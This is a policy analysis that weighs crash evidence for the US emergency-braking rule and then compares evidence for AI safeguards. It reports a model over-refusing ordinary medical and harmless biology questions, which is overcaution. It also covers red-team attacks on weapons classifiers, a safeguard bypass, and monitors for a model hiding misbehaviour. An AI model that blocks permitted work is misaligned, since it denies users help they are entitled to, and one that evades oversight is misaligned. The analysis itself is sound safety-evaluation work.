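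AEB reduced crashes less for older drivers, men, full-size pickups and fleet vehicles, and in bad weather and on poor road surfaces. An earlier analysis of the same vehicles, PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), found that cars with AEB had about 4% fewer front-to-rear crashes for every 450 kg less they weighed. PARTS tested these factors one at a time, so some of them may overlap, such as rain and wet roads, which usually occur together.

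The same data showed much weaker results for systems that keep a car in its lane. Cars with only a lane departure warning, which alerts the driver but does not steer, had 2% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, and the confidence interval included zero. Adding a system that steers the car back raised the reduction to 5.3%. Earlier research that PARTS cites found that drivers use lane systems less than other assistance features, which may explain part of the gap. All these systems looked sensible when they went on sale, but a government that had mandated the lane warning because of its design would have gained very little safety benefit.

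### Newer cars and the missing comparison group

AEB seems to have improved. Compared with cars without it, AEB reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in model years 2021 to 2023. These figures are from the results section and match those in the earlier PARTS study, but the executive summary gives 44% and 53%.

The estimates for more serious crashes also rose, from 49.1% to 58.5% for moderate or worse injuries and from 36.1% to 44.3% for fatal or serious ones. This evidence is less clear, because the PARTS report calls neither increase statistically significant in its results section but calls the first one significant in its discussion section. The safer reading is that AEB has become better at preventing crashes in general and may have become better at preventing injuries.

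Even the improvement for all crashes depends on an assumption. About half of the model year 2019 vehicles in the crash data lacked AEB, but too few vehicles from later model years lacked it for researchers to compare cars with and without AEB. Newer cars also tend to have fewer crashes for reasons unrelated to AEB, so simply comparing 2023 cars that have AEB with 2019 cars that don't would attribute those other improvements to AEB.

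PARTS dealt with this by measuring how the odds of being the striking car changed from one model year to the next among 2015 to 2019 cars without AEB. It assumed that the same yearly change continued after 2019 and removed it from the results for newer cars, so for a 2023 model it removed four years' worth. This method overstates AEB's effect if cars improved faster after 2019 for other reasons, such as better tyres or headlights, and understates it if those improvements slowed down.

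As any safeguard becomes more common, fewer products without it remain for comparison, and a mandate removes the last of them. A government that wants to know how well a required safeguard works should collect data while some products still lack it. PARTS could compare cars with and without AEB only because carmakers had recorded which cars had it and agreed to share those records.

### What the crash records leave out

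Police reports omit unreported crashes and vary from state to state. An officer at the roadside, rather than a doctor, judges how badly people are hurt. If AEB turns a crash into a minor collision that the drivers settle between themselves, the analysis counts the crash as prevented.

PARTS knew which systems each car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were switched on at the time of the crash. Its figures therefore measure the effect of equipping cars with AEB, including cars whose drivers turn it off. That is roughly the effect a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to require AEB. The effect is probably somewhat larger when AEB stays on, and that larger figure is more relevant to FMVSS 127, which forbids a dedicated off switch.

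All the cars with AEB also had forward collision warning, so the 49.1% is the combined effect of the warning and the braking. Some drivers may have braked in response to the warning before AEB did. This matters mainly for a proposal to require only one of the two.

The averages also hide differences between systems. The study grouped cars that had a single camera with cars that had a camera and radar, and it did not publish results for individual carmakers. To keep the results anonymous, PARTS reported a type of vehicle only if at least three manufacturers made models of that type. Carmakers might not have shared their data without that anonymity. But a regulator cannot tell from the published figures whether every system prevents about half of crashes or some prevent 70% and others 20%.

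### Pedestrians and darkness

The evidence for pedestrian AEB is weaker. PARTS found that cars with it had 8.5% fewer crashes in which the front of the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle, with an interval from 3.6% to 13.2%. The reduction was 10.0% for fatal or serious injuries, with a wider interval from 1.5% to 17.8%. PARTS found no clear improvement in newer cars. It left out crashes without a reported injury, because police rarely hear about them.

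IIHS had earlier found an effect about three times as large. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared vehicles with and without pedestrian AEB in models where it was optional. It used quasi-induced exposure and also counted crashes per insured vehicle year (one vehicle insured for one year), a method that requires no assumptions about cars hit from behind. The two methods gave reductions of 25 to 27% in pedestrian crashes and 29 to 30% in those that caused injury.

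Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

- Cicchino compared identical vehicles, while PARTS compared cars across 168 models and relied on statistical adjustment to make them comparable.
- Buyers who chose pedestrian AEB as an option may have been more careful drivers, which would make the IIHS figure too high.
- PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs. A system that recognises a walking adult may be worse at recognising them.
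- The IIHS study covered nearly 1,500 crashes of 2017 to 2020 models, against more than 17,000 crashes of 2015 to 2023 models in PARTS.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributes. A cautious regulator would plan on something close to the PARTS figure, which comes from more than ten times as many crashes and includes newer cars. But the IIHS design compares like with like, so its higher figure is still plausible for some systems.

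IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) is more useful on where pedestrian AEB works, because it describes a smaller group of nearly 650 crashes with detailed information on light and speed. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light. It made no difference on unlit roads at night. It also had no measurable effect on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning.

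About 650 crashes is a small number to divide by light, speed and direction, so the true effect on unlit roads may be small instead of zero. PARTS found no significant difference between conditions for pedestrian AEB, but acknowledged that its sample may have been too small to detect one, so its finding doesn't resolve the question. The result on unlit roads is still worrying, because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on such roads (IIHS, *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark*, 2022).

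IIHS also ran track tests of eight small SUVs from different manufacturers in full darkness, first with high beams and then with low beams. Most performed clearly worse than in daylight. A Volkswagen that relied on radar alone did the same in the dark, as expected, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight. The two best at night, from Toyota and Ford, combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than two with only cameras. Good headlights did not reliably help either. IIHS concluded that no single type of technology gave better results, so a rule requiring radar would not have solved the problem. The better systems were too new to appear in its crash study, so carmakers may already have been fixing the fault.

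### What NHTSA expects the stricter standard to add

All of these results concern systems that carmakers fitted before they had to comply with FMVSS 127. They show that AEB is worth having, but an opponent of FMVSS 127 could use them to argue that the market had already made the rule unnecessary. By NHTSA's count, about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of AEB.

NHTSA replied that a car can have AEB that doesn't work when it matters most. Carmakers' voluntary commitment covered only speeds up to 40 km/h (25 mph), and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds. Only about 65% of new vehicles met the tests in the agency's consumer rating programme. When NHTSA promoted electronic stability control and rear-view cameras through ratings alone, they reached only about 70% of vehicles. The agency also doubted that buyers would demand pedestrian AEB as strongly, since it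 mainly protects people outside the car.

NHTSA forecasts that the standard will prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of about $354 million a year in 2020 prices. NHTSA calculated these benefits over the whole life of the vehicles sold in one model year. Each new model year adds a similar benefit, but the country would see 362 fewer deaths in a single calendar year only after most older cars had left the road.

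The forecast treats the two kinds of AEB separately:

| NHTSA's estimates | Deaths a year in relevant crashes, 2016 to 2019 | Deaths prevented | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle ahead | 394 | 124 | 21,649 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | about 2,500 | 238 | 2,672 |

Front-to-rear crashes between light vehicles injure many people but kill far fewer than pedestrian crashes do. Pedestrian AEB therefore accounts for two-thirds of the lives NHTSA forecasts the rule will save, even though the evidence that it prevents crashes is weaker than for front-to-rear AEB. NHTSA has a reason to expect more from future systems than from existing ones, because FMVSS 127 requires them to avoid a pedestrian mannequin in the dark. But the forecast then depends on carmakers solving the problem IIHS found with pedestrian AEB in the dark.

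Most of the cost is for software. NHTSA assumed that every new vehicle would need a software upgrade, at $282 million a year, and that 5% would also need a second sensor, at $72 million. Its original proposal assumed that software alone would be enough, but it added the sensors after carmakers and suppliers objected. It measured these costs against a future in which every new car has AEB but no standard governs its performance.

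NHTSA values the benefits at between $6.2 billion and $7.6 billion, depending on the discount rate. That is at least 17 times the cost, so the rule could still be justified if the forecast is badly wrong. If pedestrian AEB brought no extra benefit, the remaining benefit would still be about $3.7 billion at the higher discount rate, using NHTSA's own values for each death and injury. That is roughly ten times the cost. If half of new vehicles needed a second sensor instead of 5%, at the same cost per sensor, the annual cost would rise to about $1 billion. Under both assumptions, the benefit would still be more than three times the cost.

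This calculation leaves out the effects of false activations. Its costs include only software and sensors, not the crashes or annoyance that a more sensitive system might cause. A large increase in false activations could therefore make the case weaker than the published ratio indicates.

The forecast also assumes that carmakers can meet the standard. When NHTSA wrote the rule, it relied on tests in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided a crash at speeds above those in its existing tests. But NHTSA reported in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (November 2026) that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, the conditions in which the stricter standard was supposed to add most to what voluntary systems already do. Its administrator, Jonathan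 Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

No crash data yet show what FMVSS 127 adds, because carmakers do not have to comply with it yet. The PARTS figures do not measure this either. The 49.1% reduction comes from comparing cars with AEB to cars without it, while the standard's benefit is the difference between AEB that meets it and AEB that does not.

Researchers could measure that difference later by comparing the crash records of cars that perform better and worse in the required tests. PARTS has already done something similar with results from NHTSA's rating programme. For FMVSS 127, researchers would need to know which cars met the standard early, and would need enough cars on the road that did not.

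## Checking the evidence for AI safeguards

No AI safeguard has evidence as good as AEB's, which comes from the crash records of millions of cars. A regulator thinking of mandating one can still ask which harm it prevents, how much of that harm, and whether anyone measured the reduction in ordinary use or only in a test. The benefit depends on two numbers:

harm prevented = harm without the safeguard × share that the safeguard stops

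Police reports supplied the number of front-to-rear crashes, and PARTS estimated that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of them. AI developers often publish a similar estimate for their safeguards, based on their own tests, but they rarely know how often the harm those safeguards are meant to prevent occurs.

The five candidates for a mandate are misuse filters, crisis protocols, labels and human confirmation, all described earlier, and age checks. An age check tries to establish that a user is an adult before letting them see certain content or use a service such as a companion chatbot.

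### What misuse filters block

Some of the most detailed figures on a misuse filter come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It describes a filter that stops a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity as the model writes and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score is high, a larger classifier scores the request and the answer together. The system stops the answer if the two scores combined pass a threshold. The probe never blocks anything by itself, so it can be oversensitive without affecting users.

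Anthropic paid outsiders to attack several versions of the filter. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk success if it worked on more than five.

| Filter version | Test queries | High-risk successes | Successes per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
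| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version of the combined filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The combined filter looks about twice as good as the separate ones, but that estimate rests on only two successful attacks. With so few, its true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per million, a range that includes the older filter's rate. The final version, with the probe, did best. After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody had found an attack that drew out all eight answers in the detail an unprotected model would give.

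Unlike the result of a braking test, a filter's score depends partly on the skill of the testers. No paid participant fully defeated the two-stage version in the table, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

To estimate false blocks, the company ran the final version of the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. The filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-block rate was at most 0.05%.

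An average over all traffic is a poor measure of how a safeguard affects users who work in biology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026, it used a much broader filter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the launch version blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic accepted many false positives.

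In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect from outside the company. They gave Fable 5 and three other models 6,845 questions from eight medical test sets and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of those in RareBench, which asks for rare disease diagnoses from lists of symptoms. The other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any written test set. These are ordinary medical questions, so practically every refusal was a false block. Fable 5 was at least as accurate as the others on the questions it answered.

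According to Anthropic's documentation, blocked requests would pass to a less capable model for an answer. Okonkwo and colleagues connected through the programming interface that software developers use and found no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded, where the user got no answer.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had cut these biology interventions by about 85%. It had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from blocked content and retrained the classifier on them. If the cut applied evenly to MedQA, refusals would fall to about 2.6%, still several times the rate of the other models. But Anthropic measured the change across its own products, so the figure for exam questions could be quite different. The filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, and The Next Web concluded that professional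 researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for that work.

A fall in false blocks is good news only if the filter still catches the dangerous requests, so a regulator needs both figures for the same version. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives both for the way Claude models handle genetic sequences, some of which encode toxins:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
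| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The uncertainty ranges for Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's toxin figures overlap, so Sonnet 5 may not have caught more toxins, but it refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 would look like the best of the three if they were judged only on how few harmless sequences they refused. A refusal also does not prove that a model recognised the hazard, since the model may have refused because the subject looked sensitive.

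The evidence on cyber filters is thinner. Fable 5 went back on sale in July 2026 with a new classifier, after a method of bypassing its safeguards led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks this method in over 99% of cases. That rate is for one known attack and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others. In September, Anthropic said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many they saw before.

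*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides a better way to measure false blocks in cybersecurity. The researchers collected 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during a competition in which they defended live computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal counted as a false block. The models date from 2024, but a regulator could use the same method with any model.

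### Whether the blocked help would have caused harm

Even a perfect filter prevents harm only if the help it blocks would have made an attack more likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without misuse filters.

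Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

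The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances.

The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it would have needed about 1,500 people in each group, roughly twenty times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise from 6.6%.

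The trial's main lesson for a regulator is that the baseline is hard to establish, even with a randomised experiment. The trial is not evidence that AI gives novices no help. Success in a laboratory is also only one step towards an attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project.

Models have also advanced since the study by Hong and colleagues, who warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". A government could reasonably require filters because of that risk, given how bad a biological attack could be, but it could not honestly publish a forecast like NHTSA's 362 deaths prevented a year.

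### Monitors for the model's own behaviour

Misuse filters are designed to detect people who want to do harm. Developers also need to notice when the model itself behaves badly, for instance by hiding that it did something it was told not to do. They can read its answers and written reasoning, but this may become less reliable because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is therefore building monitors that inspect the model's internal activity.

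Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and adds that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". Internal monitors are promising but not mature enough for a feature mandate. The probe in Anthropic's misuse filter also reads internal activity, but its task is easier because its developers could train it on examples of a defined kind of harmful exchange.

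### Crisis protocols

A crisis protocol has to recognise that a user is at risk and then respond well, and it can fail at either step. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested a protocol in which a classifier sorts each message as crisis, elevated or standard, and the model then receives instructions for that level. The instructions for crisis messages are to state concern plainly, give the number for the US suicide and crisis helpline, 988, and offer to find local helplines. The test used about 3,200 posts from three datasets and scored risky replies and refusals separately. Counting both is important because a chatbot can avoid saying anything risky by refusing to talk.

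Stopping a car is usually safer than letting it hit something, but a chatbot that stops talking can do harm, because a person in danger may feel dismissed. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to assess conversations with an open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. As users showed more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, contrary to good clinical practice. Judd tested only one model, so other chatbots may behave differently.

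Commercial chatbots have made both kinds of error. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested them in long conversations with an AI model playing vulnerable people, including a teenage girl. Some chatbots recognised the danger in her first message. In another conversation, Google's Gemini described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without referring the user to help. Grok validated the suicidal thoughts while also giving crisis lines, so it would have passed a rule that required only a helpline number.

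Researchers can also test for false alarms. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) uses a scoring guide written by specialists, in which a reply loses points if it wrongly assumes a crisis and frightens the user. But a score on sample messages does not show how often a protocol in daily use interrupts people who are not at risk. These four studies used simulated users, existing posts or rated transcripts, and none followed real users to see whether they called a helpline or came to harm. A chatbot company could learn part of this by randomly varying the wording of its protocol and counting how many users contact a helpline through the link.

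### Age checks

Of the five safeguards, age checks have the most data from real use, because British law has required them on pornography sites and some social media services since 2025. Users choose how to verify their age. In the most common method, facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie and software estimates their age, often after a "liveness" test meant to detect a photograph held up to the camera. The service lets the user in if the estimate is above a threshold, which it may set higher than 18 to allow for error. Alternatives include matching a face to a photo ID or confirming the user's age through a bank.

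The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, covers 32 services. Users completed over 69 million age checks on these services between July and December 2025, up from about 3 million in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors.

Ofcom also tracked what 8- to 14-year-olds did online and found that 8% tried to visit pornography sites. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of these children's visits lasted less than 30 seconds. That fits with children giving up at the age check, though a child might also quickly leave a site without one.

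Ofcom removed one child from the totals, and so from the average, because that child accounted for more than half of all the time the group spent on these sites. This is a normal way to treat an outlier, but it means the headline figures describe casual visitors. A safeguard may stop most children but fail the few with the most exposure.

Age checks also work less well across the country than on any single site. Nearly half (47%) of the pornography services that children visited had no checks, and some of those gained visitors as others lost them. Unlike drivers, who cannot avoid AEB by briefly switching cars, children can move to another site in seconds. Users of AI chatbots can do the same, so a test of one chatbot will overstate a rule's effect if many others don't comply.

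The results outside pornography are weaker. The share of children who came across harmful content on social media did not change, although the most harmful kinds became less common on some services. In December 2025 about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds still spent time on dating services that had age checks. Some social media companies rely on software that infers age from a user's behaviour, a method Ofcom seriously doubts.

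Nobody knows how often age checks wrongly block adults. Between July and November 2025, services judged an average of 57.8% of the users who completed a check to be old enough. The rest included children as well as adults whom the check wrongly turned away. The pass rate varied from 40% for credit card checks to 96% for checks through a bank, which probably reflects who chooses each method as well as its accuracy. Appeals could help to separate the children from the wrongly rejected adults, but only six services gave Ofcom data on successful appeals.

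### Labels on AI-made content

For a label to have any effect, the developer's system must mark the content, a platform must read the mark and display it, and a viewer must notice the label and draw the right conclusion.

Most experiments on AI labels test only the last step, how people respond to a label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this with a representative sample of British adults, who read texts about a policy, some labelled as AI-written. People rated the labelled texts as less accurate and were less interested in the policy. The labels had no statistically significant effect on their support for the policy or their worry about misinformation. The researchers attached the labels themselves, so the experiment did not measure how often real platforms would detect a mark in AI-written text and show a label.

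The fall in perceived accuracy is harder to judge than a fall in crashes. It helps if the text is false, but if the text is true, the label has made readers doubt something they should have believed, much like a false activation of emergency braking. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment that found this effect with images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-made pictures, but also more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Some people apparently took the absence of a label as a sign that a claim was true.

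The wording of a label affects how well it works. One study reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* compares labels that say how content was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI use barely changed whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing. However, warnings require someone to decide what is misleading, and the main practical advantage of labelling everything a system produces is that it avoids that decision.

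These experiments are more rigorous than most of the evidence on AI safeguards because researchers assigned the labels at random and could compare similar groups. The results suggest that a simple "made with AI" label has a small, partly unwanted effect. The experiments measured beliefs and intentions, so the effect of labels on fraud or election results remains unknown.

### Human confirmation before an agent acts

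*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common form of this safeguard. The system first blocks any action its rules forbid, then automatically allows low-risk actions its rules permit, and refers everything else to a person. The developer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone.

Permission requests work as a safeguard only if people read them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), just three of 16 AI agent users said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" option simply to make them go away. The sample is tiny and came partly from university mailing lists, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, also concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of trust.

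Confirmation also fails in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a single session. In 31 the request did not tell the user what would happen to the files (some reports fall into both groups). The reports show how confirmation fails but not how often, because cases where a user prevented harm by refusing a request go unreported.

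Even a careful reader can approve something harmful if each step looks innocent. Suppose a user tells an agent never to share a tax form. The agent moves the form into a project folder, then asks permission to send the folder to a colleague. The request is accurate, but the user has probably forgotten what is in the folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the request repeat the user's original restriction, name the exact recipient and state the combined effect of the earlier steps.

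Other designs aim to ask users for permission less often. *Options, Not Clicks* presents a system that lets people set limits in advance, such as a rule against sending a certain file to anyone. Its users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as people who received ordinary requests. This is a sensible change in behaviour, but only indirect evidence that the system would reduce deleted files or mistaken payments.

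### Why the evidence lags behind

Unlike front-to-rear crashes, some of the harms that AI safeguards are meant to prevent happen too rarely to show whether the safeguards work. If a certain kind of AI-assisted attack would otherwise happen once every ten years on average, a country would need about 30 years without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Other harms, such as suicidal crises and deleted files, are common enough to study, but nobody collects the data.

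Police record car crashes independently of carmakers. The equivalent records for AI are conversation logs, which belong to the companies and contain very private information. The harm usually happens outside the conversation, so a hospital treating someone after a suicide attempt has no routine way of knowing whether they had been talking to a chatbot, or which safeguards it had.

A filter can also become less effective without changing, because attackers adapt. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system to search for weaknesses in its biological weapons filter. The company judged that this system did at least as well as the outsiders it had paid to attack the filter between April and September. Continuous testing of this kind is probably the only way to keep evidence about a filter up to date, but here the company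 is testing its own filter.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Hong and colleagues gave their participants GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial, because OpenAI had just released it. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic replaced the filter in August. PARTS needed eight years of crash data, but a 2017 car mostly kept its original AEB system over that time. Regulators may get more lasting evidence by testing a safeguard the same way on each new model version, because the trend remains useful after any one result is out of date.

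### How the five compare

Age checks rank first because they are the only safeguard here with field data on the behaviour they are meant to change, though the results are mixed. Misuse filters have better test data, and a regulator who gave more weight to controlled tests could reasonably put them first. Labels rank third because the experiments on them, though good, found little benefit. Crisis protocols target a harm that is easy to recognise, but researchers have tested them mainly on simulated users or existing text. The best evidence so far on human confirmation is about how it fails.

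| Rank | Safeguard | Harm | Best evidence of an effect | False blocks or false alarms | Field outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age checks | Children seeing adult content | Tracking of children's visits to pornography sites | Unknown, with few data on appeals | Short visits to pornography sites, but no overall change in harmful content seen on social media |
| 2 | Misuse filters | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Over 1,700 hours of attacks on one filter | At most 0.05% of all traffic for one filter; 17.4% of medical exam questions for another | None measured |
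| 3 | Labels on AI-made content | Deception | Randomised experiments on belief | More doubt about true content | None measured |
| 4 | Crisis protocols | Suicide and self-harm | Simulated conversations and ratings by clinicians | Measurable on sample messages, unknown in use | None measured |
| 5 | Human confirmation | Damaging actions by agents | Small user studies of improved requests | Up to hundreds of requests per session | Reports of failures, with no count of successes |

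## Writing the performance requirement

Most new cars already had AEB, so a rule that only required them to have it would have changed very little. NHTSA wanted the systems to get better and therefore had to specify how well they must work, in terms that carmakers could design for and a laboratory could check.

US law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. A practicable standard may still force companies to improve their technology. In its November 2024 answer to carmakers' petitions against the rule, NHTSA (2024) argued that a standard can be practicable even if no car on sale passes every test. The need for safety was its main reason for requiring cars to avoid the crash completely, when some carmakers wanted it to accept a low-speed impact. Because the terms must be objective, FMVSS 127 has pages of detail about test conditions,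 including a 0.4 km/h tolerance for the mannequin's walking speed.

### Requirements with and without a test

Only some parts of the standard come with a track test. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US government's online text of the rule, requires AEB to work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h when the car is about to hit a vehicle ahead. For pedestrians the upper limit is 73 km/h. NHTSA calls this speed-range rule an equipment requirement and has no performance test for it. The fastest track test is at 100 km/h.

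The untested part of the requirement prevents a carmaker from building a system that passes every test but shuts itself off at 101 km/h. But a system that brakes late or weakly at 130 km/h probably complies, because the rule doesn't define good performance at that speed.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade association, complained that the equipment requirement was not objective because NHTSA had not defined when a crash is "imminent". NHTSA replied that the word has its ordinary meaning and that Congress had used it without a definition. But it deleted the word from the performance requirement to make clear that the track tests check whether the car warns the driver and avoids touching the target, not when the brakes come on.

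The system must also monitor itself and show the driver a warning light if it detects a fault or if dirt on a sensor reduces its performance below the standard. Carmakers wanted a list of the faults it must detect. NHTSA refused because a list would leave out faults specific to one design. It said that a test would typically create an obvious failure, such as by cutting the system's power. After detecting a fault, the car may reduce or disable AEB as long as it tells the driver.

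Carmakers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, except in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies. Other controls, such as a towing mode, may disable it as a side effect. AEB must normally return to its full setting each time the driver starts the car.

Carmakers objected that drivers sometimes need to switch AEB off, such as at a racetrack, in a parade or with a kayak overhanging the windscreen. Volkswagen submitted data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where an off switch is legal. Over 12 million trips, only 0.2% of the cars had their AEB switched off more than ten times. NHTSA answered that European roads and drivers differ from American ones. That is a weak reply to the only field data on the question, but the data do not settle much either. If hardly anyone uses the switch, allowing it would lead to few deaths, but few drivers would miss it if it were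 banned.

### The tests on the track

eCFR lists every scenario NHTSA may run. The table leaves out two further tests for unneeded braking.

| Scenario | Speed of the test car | What the target does | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h with some driver braking | Stands still | Day |
| Slower vehicle | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h with some driver braking | Travels at 20 km/h | Day |
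| Braking vehicle | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without driver braking | Travels 12 to 40 m ahead at the same speed, then brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 *g* | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10 to 60 km/h | Walks at 5 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | Moves at 8 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Moves at 5 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10 to 55 km/h | Faces away from the car | Day and dark |
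| Adult walking along the road | 10 to 65 km/h | Walks ahead of the car at 5 km/h | Day and dark |

The car passes a run only if it doesn't touch the target. "Driver braking" means a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 *g*. This simulates a driver who reacts but brakes too gently. "Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and NHTSA tests the car separately on low and high beams. In the daytime version of the first crossing test, the agency can also place the mannequin so that the edge of the car would hit it.

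The test speeds roughly match the crashes that NHTSA wants to prevent. In the preamble to the rule, NHTSA reported that about 60% of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened on roads with a limit of 60 mph (97 km/h) or less. The match is worse for pedestrians. In 47% of cases where the front of a light vehicle killed a pedestrian, the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h) or more, and no pedestrian test goes that fast. The tests in the dark match pedestrian deaths better, since 77% of those deaths happen in the dark.

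The test conditions are otherwise close to ideal, with a dry, straight, nearly level road, clean sensors and a temperature between 0 and 40 °C. NHTSA does not test in rain or fog, while the car is turning, or with cyclists. A car that passes every test may therefore still hit someone in the rain. NHTSA accepted this because a test in the rain would be much harder to repeat exactly.

### How speed forces earlier decisions

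The formulas given earlier for the stopping distance (*v*²/2*a*) and the latest time to collision (*v*/2*a*) show how much the test speed matters. At 0.9 *g*, which is about the hardest an ordinary car brakes on a good dry road, they give:

| Speed | Stopping distance at 0.9 *g* | Latest time to collision for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 0.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 28 m | 1.3 s |
| 100 km/h | 44 m | 1.6 s |
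| 145 km/h | 92 m | 2.3 s |

Doubling the speed doubles the warning time the system needs and quadruples the distance. Brakes also take time to build up force. In its petition, the Alliance assumed that deceleration grows by 3 *g* per second, so the car takes 0.3 seconds to reach 0.9 *g*. This delay raises the distance needed at 100 km/h to about 48 metres and the warning time to about 1.7 seconds.

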